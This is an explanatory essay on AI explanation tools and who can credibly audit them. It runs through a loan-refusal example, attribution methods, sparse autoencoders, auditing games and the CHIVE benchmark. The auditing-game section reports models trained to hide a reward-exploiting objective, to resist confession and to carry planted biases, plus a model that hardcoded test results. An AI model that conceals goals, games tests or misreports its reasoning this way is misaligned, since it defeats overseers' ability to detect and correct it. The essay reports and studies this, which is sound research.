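# Can AI developers credibly audit their own explanation tools, and when is independent evaluation needed?

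## Explanation tools and the people who check them

An explanation tool is a method or piece of software that gives an account of why an AI model produced a certain output, or why it behaves as it does more generally. Developers want such tools because a modern model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, called parameters, and nobody can tell why the model did something just by reading them. Companies use these explanations to find faults in their models, and sometimes to justify decisions to the people affected. The organisation that tests a tool is usually the one that built it or that benefits when people believe it. How much this self-testing proves depends on the claim being tested and on who needs to be convinced.

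Suppose a lender runs a woman's loan application through a model and refuses it because the score is below the lender's cut-off. The refusal letter gives the main factors, in order, as low income, existing debt and a short time in her current job. She suspects that the real reason was her postcode, which isn't on the list. She can't test whether the list is accurate, because she has only the letter and her own data, and no way to run the model again with a different address. The lender can run it as often as it likes, but it also wants to avoid a discrimination claim. The company that wrote the explanation software may know the software thoroughly, but it has never seen her file.

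India's central bank requires a lender that rejects a loan application to give the main reasons in writing, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment from that February about a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing too low. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation she could understand and use to challenge the decision, and that giving her the algorithm alone would not be enough.

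### The kinds of tool

Write f for the lender's model and x for the applicant's data, so that f(x) is her score. **Feature attribution** gives each entry in x a number for how far it pushed the score up or down. LIME, one of the two best-known methods, makes many slightly altered copies of x, runs f on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, with the most weight on the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference population instead. It starts from the average score in that population, swaps in her own values one feature at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all the possible orders of swapping. The contributions then add up to the gap between her score and the average:

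φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average score

The list in the lender's letter would be the top few entries of a ranking like this.

A **counterfactual explanation** is a small change to x that flips the decision, found by search. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives the typical form: Mr Smith would have received the loan had his income been €10,000 higher. The EU Court suggested something close to this, that a company might tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In principle, attribution and counterfactuals need only the ability to run f many times, so they work on almost any model.

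Large language models need different tools, because their input is running text and much of what researchers want to know is in the activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes between input and output. A **sparse autoencoder** rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable thing, such as chocolate in a recipe. Somebody still has to work out what each entry stands for, typically by reading the texts on which it is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that the output of such tools needs interpretation.

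Newer tools turn activations into prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations. The rationale is that a text good enough to rebuild the activation must carry much of the information in it. However, the team points out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. Their trained tools recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations but still produce false specifics. Given a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never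 mentioned.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool, the activation oracle, which answers a researcher's questions about an activation. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it learns from questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) or about the words just before and after the activation.

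The easiest explanation to produce is **a model's own written reasoning**. If the lender used a language model to assess applications, it could paste the model's step-by-step text into the letter. That text would probably read well, but plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people, differs from faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what drives the model's behaviour. Researchers have several partial tests for faithfulness. Written reasoning may also be covering less and less of how models solve problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

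An **audit tool** is software for searching a model for faults or hidden behaviour, whether or not it explains anything. For example, a script might submit ten thousand invented loan applications in pairs, identical except for the postcode, and count the refusals. The script gives no reason for any single decision, but it might do more to test the applicant's suspicion than a list of factors would. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, use the term more broadly, for any software, service or framework that people use to audit AI systems. They collected 390 such tools and sorted them into seven stages of audit work. Explainability is one category within one stage, next to accuracy and fairness testing.

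Some tools do both jobs. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, Fraser-Taliente's team read descriptions of its activations, which repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The descriptions led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The team could therefore treat the descriptions as a lead and use the training data as proof. A false lead would have wasted some of the developer's time, but the applicant has only the list and no training data to look through.

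### A sound method and an honest answer

Whether the list is true depends on two separate questions. The first is method validity, or whether a method such as SHAP generally identifies the factors that drive models of this sort. The second is honest use, or whether the lender ran SHAP on the model that scored this applicant, with her data and defensible settings, and then printed the result. Both questions need a good answer, because a lender could make up a list while citing an excellent method, or run a poor method in good faith and send out a false list.

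Researchers can study an explanation method on public data and their own models before anyone applies for a loan. The evidence of whether a lender used the method honestly is in the lender's own records: the model version, the stored application, the settings and the raw output. This evidence is easily lost. In *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), one survey participant described teams retraining their models every day or every hour in fields such as financial services. By the time an applicant complains, the model that refused her may no longer exist unless the lender kept a copy.

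*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) points out that the company controls both the model and the set-up of the explanation algorithm. The company could publish the model so that users or a regulator can check explanations against it. Otherwise, outsiders have to collect many decisions with their explanations and try to judge from those alone whether the explanations are accurate.

The EU Court's wording also bears on honest use, because the company must describe the procedure and principles it *actually applied*. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal commentary, adds that this covers any discrepancy between the actual profiling and the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer. If a company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which examines it and decides how much, if any, the customer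 may see.

The two questions are hard to separate. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on one model's prediction for one person, using a model trained on a standard income dataset with 12 input features. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while DiCE, a method built on counterfactuals, put the most weight on the ninth, though nobody had tampered with anything. They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its prediction, so each method relies on its own assumptions. A lender could therefore try all four and report the explanation that suits it best without fabricating anything, and every step except that choice would pass inspection. To catch this, a checker would need to know whether the lender fixed its method before seeing the results.

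A determined lender could go further and rig the model itself. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), LIME and SHAP can both return fair-looking reasons for a model that discriminates.

### Who plays which part

The *model developer* trains the model, and the *tool maker* writes the explanation software. The *deployer* uses the model to make decisions, which in the running example is what the lender does. The *affected person* is the applicant. The *regulator* sets and enforces the rules, and may be the only outsider with the power to demand records. (The EU AI Act has its own legal definitions of some of these roles.)

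In the Austrian case, the scoring firm was separate from the company that refused the contract, and the customer needed information that the scoring firm held. Often, though, the same firm is developer, tool maker and deployer. Bordt and colleagues call both the developer and the user of a decision system the "creator", reasoning that the developer builds the system for the user and their interests typically align. That seems right as far as the applicant is concerned, since neither the developer nor the user gains much from helping her contest a refusal.

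Anthropic, for example, fills all three roles. It trains Claude and runs it as a product, its researchers built the tool that turns Claude's activations into text, and it used that tool to audit Claude before release. It has released the tool's training code and trained versions of the tool for open models, which helps outsiders a lot in checking whether the method is valid. But they can't use those releases to rerun the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 or to find out which descriptions the staff read and set aside, so the releases hardly help them check whether Anthropic used the tool honestly.

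People who use explanation tools built by others may not trust them. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked builders of AI systems whether they trusted the output of explanation methods. None of the 19 who answered trusted it fully, and 63 per cent distrusted it outright. The sample is tiny and dates from 2023, before the activation-to-text tools above, so it's weak evidence about current tools. Still, the respondents' work involved AI transparency, mainly for debugging and accuracy, and a tool that is good enough for debugging may not be good enough for a refusal letter.

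### First-, second- and third-party audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It distinguishes *verification*, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from *evaluation*, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation. An auditor could be good at verifying that the lender ran SHAP on this application but bad at evaluating whether SHAP works on such models, or the reverse.

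Audits are classified by party according to the auditor's relation to what is being audited. In a **first-party audit**, an organisation examines itself, as when the lender's own staff test its explanations. This is self-assessment even if the staff belong to a separate department, although Ojewale and colleagues count internal auditors as independent if they work apart from the product team. Self-assessment can still produce unfavourable findings. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the activation-to-text method's descriptions often contain significant false claims, which makes them hard to rely on. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped write the original paper on the method, and Bazzani did the work in an Anthropic fellowship.

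In a **second-party audit**, a customer checks a supplier. The lender would be doing one if it bought its scoring model and checked the vendor's explanations before signing. It has money at stake and so has reason to be sceptical, but it is checking on its own behalf. It wants scores that predict repayment and letters that hold up if an applicant complains, and an explanation could meet both needs while leaving out the postcode.

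A **third-party audit** is done by a body outside the developer and its customers, with no stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues write that disinterested assessors often can't see enough to assess the risk, while companies can draw on inside access but their statements lack the credibility of a disinterested source.

There are three main positions on who should check explanation tools. The first is that self-assessment is enough, because the developer knows the system best and can test it most thoroughly. The second is that someone with nothing to gain should check every explanation tool people rely on. The third is that the need for outside evaluation depends on risk, so a tool that explains mortgage refusals needs it but one that explains film recommendations doesn't.

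Actual proposals tend to combine internal and external auditing. Ojewale and colleagues grant that internal auditors get better access and more cooperation, and that their work can support accountability if it is well designed, but they see an equally important role for outsiders. Brundage and colleagues want a baseline of outside auditing for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and a more demanding level for the companies closest to the front. Their proposal leaves out firms that only deploy other companies' models, so it would not cover a lender that buys its model from another company.

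## How an explanation tool is tested when no answer key exists

Neither an outside auditor nor the lender's own staff can check the lender's list of reasons against the true reasons, because nobody has a record of them. If the lender already knew what drove the applicant's score, it wouldn't need an explanation tool. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and the same tool can do well on one test and badly on another.

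### Faithful, plausible, stable, useful

Besides being faithful or plausible, an explanation can be stable or useful. It is **stable** if it stays roughly the same when someone reruns the tool or changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter. It is **useful** if it helps someone do a task better, such as finding a bug or predicting what the model will do next.

An explanation can be plausible and still leave out the most important cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that listed 14 television shows and asked for a short story about any two of them. The model, Qwen3-8B, picked *Phineas and Ferb* in every response, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity is a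 sensible reason to pick a show, so the reasoning was plausible, but it left out the main cause, which was the show's position on the list.

If software printed "low income, existing debt, short time in current job" in every refusal letter, its explanations would be perfectly stable but would contain no information about the model. Telling the applicant that her score depended on her financial data would be faithful but useless. An explanation can also be useful while partly false, like those from the activation-to-text tool that led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty Russian training examples.

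### Why every test is a proxy

The true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, so nobody can check an explanation against it directly. A tester has to measure something else that should accompany faithfulness, and hope that it does.

They can come apart badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made an answer key by generating artificial activations from 3,200 features that they had chosen themselves, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four leading designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations, to see whether the learned dictionaries would match the real features. The usual measure of quality is how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations:

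explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (variance of the originals)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In the more realistic of the two set-ups, where some features are much more common than others, all four designs scored about 0.71. Three of them had found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth had found 43 per cent. Fraser-Taliente's team reports the same kind of figure, 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, for its activation-to-text tool. The result doesn't carry over directly to a different tool, but it's a good reason not to read that figure as "60 to 80 per cent true".

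A real model has no list of 3,200 features to check an explanation against. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its published safety reports, uses interpretability tools for questions with no available ground truth, such as whether a model has recognised, without saying so in its output, that it is being evaluated. Developers most need the tools in cases like this, where the tools' answers are hardest to check.

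### Removing the important features

One test is to remove the features that the tool ranks as important and see whether the model's output changes. For the loan applicant, a tester would replace her income with an average one and run the lender's model again. If low income counted against her, her score should rise. A fuller version removes all the features one by one in ranked order and compares the effect with that of removing them in random order. With photographs, testers blank out or blur the pixels that the tool ranked highest and measure how the model's confidence in its label changes.

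A photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the deleted pixels mattered. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) traces this objection to work from 2017. Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tool ranks the features of every example in the training and test data. The tester deletes the top-ranked share from all of them, trains a new model from scratch on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with holes, the holes in the test data are no longer unfamiliar. If its accuracy falls much further than it does after random deletion, the deleted features carried real information.

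Some popular methods do poorly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) uses ROAR to compare methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, the retrained model got no worse until the researchers had deleted the 70 per cent of pixels ranked most important. Four other methods picked out pixels that did matter. Among those four, the methods with smoother maps scored slightly higher, and smoothing the map of a lower-scoring method raised its score to match the others, so the score partly reflects how smooth a map is.

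Steady accuracy is hard to interpret, because either the tool picked features that don't matter or the same information was available elsewhere in the input. Suppose the lender deletes postcodes and retrains, and the new model infers the neighbourhood from the branch where each person applied. The postcode looks unimportant because accuracy hasn't dropped, although it may have led the original model to reject this woman's application. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the retrained model isn't the one the tool was explaining. ROAR therefore measures which features are informative about repayment, while the applicant wants to know which ones the lender's model used.

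### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from a weaker requirement. If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys the learning. They tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model's decision. The procedure is simple:

1. Make a map for the trained model.
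2. Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down to the input.
3. Make a new map at each stage and measure how much it resembles the original.

A second version of the test compared the maps of a properly trained model with those of a model trained to memorise shuffled training labels.

Plain gradients (how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly) and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and a variant of it failed because their maps barely changed however much of the model the researchers wrecked. The researchers also ran an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training data, and its outputs closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People had found those maps convincing because they traced the outline of the bird. For other methods, the maps from a wrecked model still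 looked right even though their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. People who judged maps by eye had therefore been checking only whether they looked plausible.

Failing this test is fairly strong evidence against a tool, with some exceptions discussed below, but passing it proves little. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a map of random noise gets an excellent score, since two batches of noise never resemble each other. It also showed that a faithful map should stay partly the same after some randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the lake matter, so a correct map will leave it blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

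Sparse autoencoders have also had trouble with this check. To find out whether the dictionary entries mean anything, researchers usually have one language model describe an entry from the texts that activate it, then measure how well a language model can use that description to tell where the entry is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings the scores were similar. A random network still passes along some structure from its input text, so an autoencoder can find an entry that responds to one particular word. "This responds to the word *bank*" is then an accurate description, even though the network has learned nothing. The trained and random models did differ in how many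 different words activated each entry. Entries became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones.

Other measures are better at distinguishing real models from random ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for these tools, autoencoders trained on a real model clearly beat those trained on a random one on most of the measures that use labelled concepts, but those trained on the random model scored higher on one measure. Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the model. Their partly random tools scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for making precise edits to the model's behaviour, against 0.72. If a developer truthfully reported only an interpretability score of 0.87, readers would not know that a partly random tool scores the same.

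### Planting a behaviour

Researchers can also create an answer key by training a real language model to have a secret. They then give the model to investigators who don't know the secret and see whether the tool helps them find it. Researchers call this test an auditing game, and they call the altered model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that rewards it. They had trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. Four teams and one model are a small sample, and people who know the answer can't play the same game again.

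Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter open model, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some versions of the model on example conversations and others on documents that described the model as having that behaviour. They also trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which produced 56 models, one for each combination.

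In each set-up, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess matched. The team ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, for instance to make the target continue a raw piece of text outside the usual chat format, and did not use the target's internals. The top one reached 58.0 per cent. Tools that did use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models (trained on documents, with the milder training against confession). On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than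 with chat alone.

Some tools did well in particular cases, which the averages don't show. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model showed only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version of that model, the behaviour was found in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the tools that wrote varied prompts each found it in 15.

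An auditing game measures the tool and the investigator together, so a good tool can fail if the investigator uses it badly. One target model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder found entries about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A tool can also make an investigation worse. One altered the target's activations to make it more "honest", but the target began reporting faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent as the agent followed false leads.

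A more serious doubt is whether planted behaviours resemble real ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues compared the activations of 33 doctored models with those of the original models. Even on text unrelated to the planted behaviour, they could tell what the training had been about. They think these signals are artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many goals and would leave fainter, more scattered traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models in seven ways. The training method strongly affected how easily the tools could interpret a model, and more realistic training often made models harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, and that a model's performance on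 validation tests predicts how well a tool will recover the planted behaviour. A tool's score in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the target model was made. Sheshadri and colleagues accept much of this, and warn that testing on one kind of target could create false confidence.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a test that used behaviour nobody had planted in the model. They reasoned that a good explanation should help people predict what the model would do if the input were different. If the applicant's low income explains why the model rejected her, someone who reads the explanation should expect a higher income to change the result. The tester can raise the income in the input and check whether the result changes.

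Their main example concerns a short function in an animation script, which a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With the values 10 and 2, this returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied more on the names than on the arithmetic. Other edits support this. The model was wrong 57 per cent of the time with the names `upper` and `lower`, and 20 per cent with `range` and `offset`. Adding a code comment that explained what each parameter did barely helped.

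The team built a system called CHIVE to automate investigations like this. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, typically 10 to 15 times. A separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs before and after each edit, always using the same yes-or-no question. Other checks then remove badly supported investigations.

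From each investigation, the researchers take up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between. The false claims are still plausible, since Opus selected each one as promising enough to test. The labels come only from the measured effects of the edits, not from CHIVE's written explanations, which can be wrong.

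A predictor, normally Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original conversation and a claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it gets nothing else. In the other conditions, it can call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, the activation-to-text tool from Fraser-Taliente's team, or a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each dictionary entry. If a tool explains anything that isn't already obvious from the conversation, the predictor should be more accurate with it than in the baseline.

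It didn't. The table gives the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Two other companies' models also served as predictors. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
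| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + activation-to-text tool | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| + sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools clearly hurt Gemini. The results were the same for the second target model, Qwen3-8B, including when it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers tried more tool calls, different settings and rewritten instructions, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to look for a set-up in which the tools would help. Members of the team had helped to build two of the three tools, so they had reason to want them to work.

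The activation-to-text tool changed the predictors' answers to more than a tenth of the claims, but the good changes and the bad ones roughly cancelled out. In one bad case, Gemma had filled in a streamer's name, xqc, which the user never mentioned and which Gemma had copied from a default setting in the prompt. The tool's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked the name because xqc was famous, and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had narrowly favoured the right answer.

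The outputs nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they rarely stated that one caused the other. The activation-to-text tool did so for 3 of 479 claims where the edit actually affected the behaviour.

The same kinds of tool had helped in auditing games, probably because a planted secret tends to show up in the activations as a concept that doesn't belong there. If a model's activations represent AI regulation when someone asks it for a recipe, an investigator has a lead. In the `randomNum` case, the cause is visible in the prompt alongside dozens of other possible causes, so spotting an out-of-place concept doesn't help. Karvonen and colleagues describe the earlier benefit as clear, which seems a bit generous given the mixed AuditBench figures, but activation oracles did help with several planted behaviours there and they didn't help here.

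The team acknowledges the test's limits. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit themselves, so nobody needs a tool for this task. The test is a stand-in for harder cases where no clean edit exists. It covers only tools that read activations, and the predictor couldn't alter anything, because altering the prompt would have revealed the answer. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score. The researchers treat the result as a bad sign for the harder cases, which seems about right, though it doesn't show that the tools are useless there.

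These tools might be defended as a way to come up with ideas rather than judge them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at the four published case studies in which Fraser-Taliente's team had used the activation-to-text tool this way, including the Russian reply. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses at it. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing slightly easier. A tool could still be useful for flagging oddities across thousands of conversations that nobody would otherwise read.

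CHIVE also gives some evidence about models' own explanations. Training models on CHIVE's results made them much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well, so there was no sign that a model has inside knowledge of itself. The explanations that models wrote after being trained to explain their behaviour in full helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

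### When the choice of test decides the verdict

Guided Backpropagation has now failed two tests. Its maps changed little when the model was randomised, and 70 per cent of the pixels it marked as important were dispensable. Yet it did well on two other tests. When Binder and colleagues blurred patches of an image in the order that each method ranked them, without retraining the model, it substantially beat the gradient methods that had outperformed it under randomisation. It also passed a modified randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the right object each time and looked different for a random model. This suggests that the original randomisation failure had as much to do with the images as with the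 method.

Whether Guided Backpropagation looks faithful depends on the test, and the same is true of newer tools. An activation oracle looks excellent when tested on the hidden view about AI regulation and worthless on CHIVE. A company could publish either result without saying anything false.

Comparing tools with each other doesn't settle whether an explanation is correct. Bordt and colleagues' experiment, in which SHAP and DiCE pointed to different features of the same person's data, is a typical case of what researchers call the disagreement problem. The data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) usually look at the top five to ten features. They count two explanations as disagreeing if the top features differ, if their order differs, or if a feature raises the score in one explanation and lowers it in the other. They mostly ignore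 the exact numbers. The same differences would reach the loan applicant, whose letter contains only the top few reasons in order. Agreement between tools would be somewhat reassuring, but a rigged model can fool both LIME and SHAP.

### What researchers actually test

Because so much depends on the test, it would help if researchers routinely ran several, but most don't. Nauta and colleagues reviewed about 300 papers for *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) and found that a third offered only anecdotes, typically a few examples that looked good. Another 58 per cent measured something quantitatively. The review listed 12 properties that a good explanation might have. Of the papers that introduced a method and measured any of these properties, most measured only one or two. Those that measured only one often chose coherence, which is roughly whether the explanation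 fits what people already believe.

Tests with people are rarer, but estimates vary. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7 per cent, had tested a method on people. That figure is probably too low, because the search relied on titles and abstracts and would miss user studies mentioned only in the main text. The team notes that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7 per cent. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11 per cent and claimed tests of faithfulness in 56 per cent. Nauta's team had put the share with user tests at about one in five.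 A tenth to a fifth seems a fair guess for papers at the major conferences, and less for the field as a whole.

Many of the existing human tests are weak. Of Suh's 128 papers, 13 didn't say how many people took part. Many used students in place of doctors or pilots, and some just asked participants whether they found the output explainable, which measures only plausibility.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar imbalance when it reviewed research on recommendation systems in *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025). In the studies it reviewed, researchers checked whether a system was built to their specification much more often than whether it worked as intended in the real world. CSET cautions that this pattern may not hold in other areas.

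Moshkovitz and colleagues think that the field should settle what explanations are for, and how to tell a good one, before it produces more methods. Deep learning also got its methods before its theory, but they argue that it always had a clear measure of progress, because everyone could see predictions getting better, and that explanation research has no equivalent. CHIVE may be a step towards such a measure, at least for behaviour that a tester can switch on and off by editing a prompt.

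They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Nearly a quarter either hadn't tested faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44 per cent said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. The most common check, also used by 44 per cent, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This catches some bad tools, but it fails in the cases where explanations matter most. If the lender's model refused the applicant because of her postcode, a faithful tool would put the postcode at the top of the list, and a credit expert who knows that postcodes shouldn't count might well decide that the tool was broken.

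## The argument against developers assessing their own tools

A developer's favourable report on its own explanation tool may be entirely correct. The argument against self-assessment is about how far the report should persuade someone who can't check it, such as the loan applicant. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer gains if people believe that the tool works.
2. Tests of explanation tools involve many choices, and these choices change the score.
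3. Readers see the score but not the choices.
4. Therefore, a favourable report from the developer is weak evidence that the tool is good.

### How much a pass should persuade

Suppose the company that supplied the lender's explanation software announces that the software passed a faithfulness test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence that a reader should then have in the tool:

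P(good | pass) = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the reader's confidence before the announcement, a is the chance that a good tool passes, and b is the chance that a bad tool passes.

In an invented example, the reader starts at even odds, so p is 0.5. The supplier passes 95 per cent of good tools and 60 per cent of bad ones, so its pass raises the reader's confidence that a tool is good to 0.475 ÷ 0.775, or about 61 per cent. An outside tester passes 90 per cent of good tools and 15 per cent of bad ones, so its pass raises that confidence to about 86 per cent, even though the tester recognises slightly fewer good tools. A pass multiplies the odds that the tool is good by a ÷ b, which is about 1.6 for the supplier and 6 for the outside tester.

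With the same numbers, a fail reported by either the developer or an outsider lowers the reader's confidence to about 11 per cent, so the developer's admission is about as believable as the outsider's report. That's a reason to take CHIVE's disappointing results seriously, since some concerned the team's own tools.

A high b can come from the test rather than the tester, because some tests pass almost any tool. Korznikov and colleagues also replaced a language model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. One of their partly random autoencoders did about as well as a standard fully trained design, and sometimes better. An outside evaluator who relied on this test would also pass the partly random autoencoder.

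### The developer's stake

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, warns that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It quotes the engineering association IEEE, which called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest". Assessors have a conflict of interest if they have a reason to prefer one verdict, even if they don't act on it. A supplier wants sales, a researcher wants to publish, and an AI company may want to reassure people about a model it's about to release.

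The best reply is that bad tools also hurt developers, because false leads waste their staff's time. This is a fairly good reply for tools that a developer uses to debug its own models. It fails for the refusal letter, because a list that wrongly omits the applicant's postcode harms the lender only if somebody finds out.

### Choices that change the score

In a removal test on photographs, the tester has to replace each deleted pixel with something, such as black, the average colour, random noise or a blur of the surrounding area. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that their ranking depended heavily on the replacement.

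They proved that this happens even with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose one input, x, is the number of payments the applicant has missed, and its weight is w. Replacing x with zero changes her score by w × x. Adding random noise to x changes her score by w times the noise, whatever x is. If she has never missed a payment, this input looks irrelevant when the tester uses zeros but may look like the most important one when the tester uses noise. Testing with zeros therefore favours methods that multiply each weight by the applicant's value, while testing with noise favours methods that look at the weights alone. Both tests are common, and a tester could defend either.

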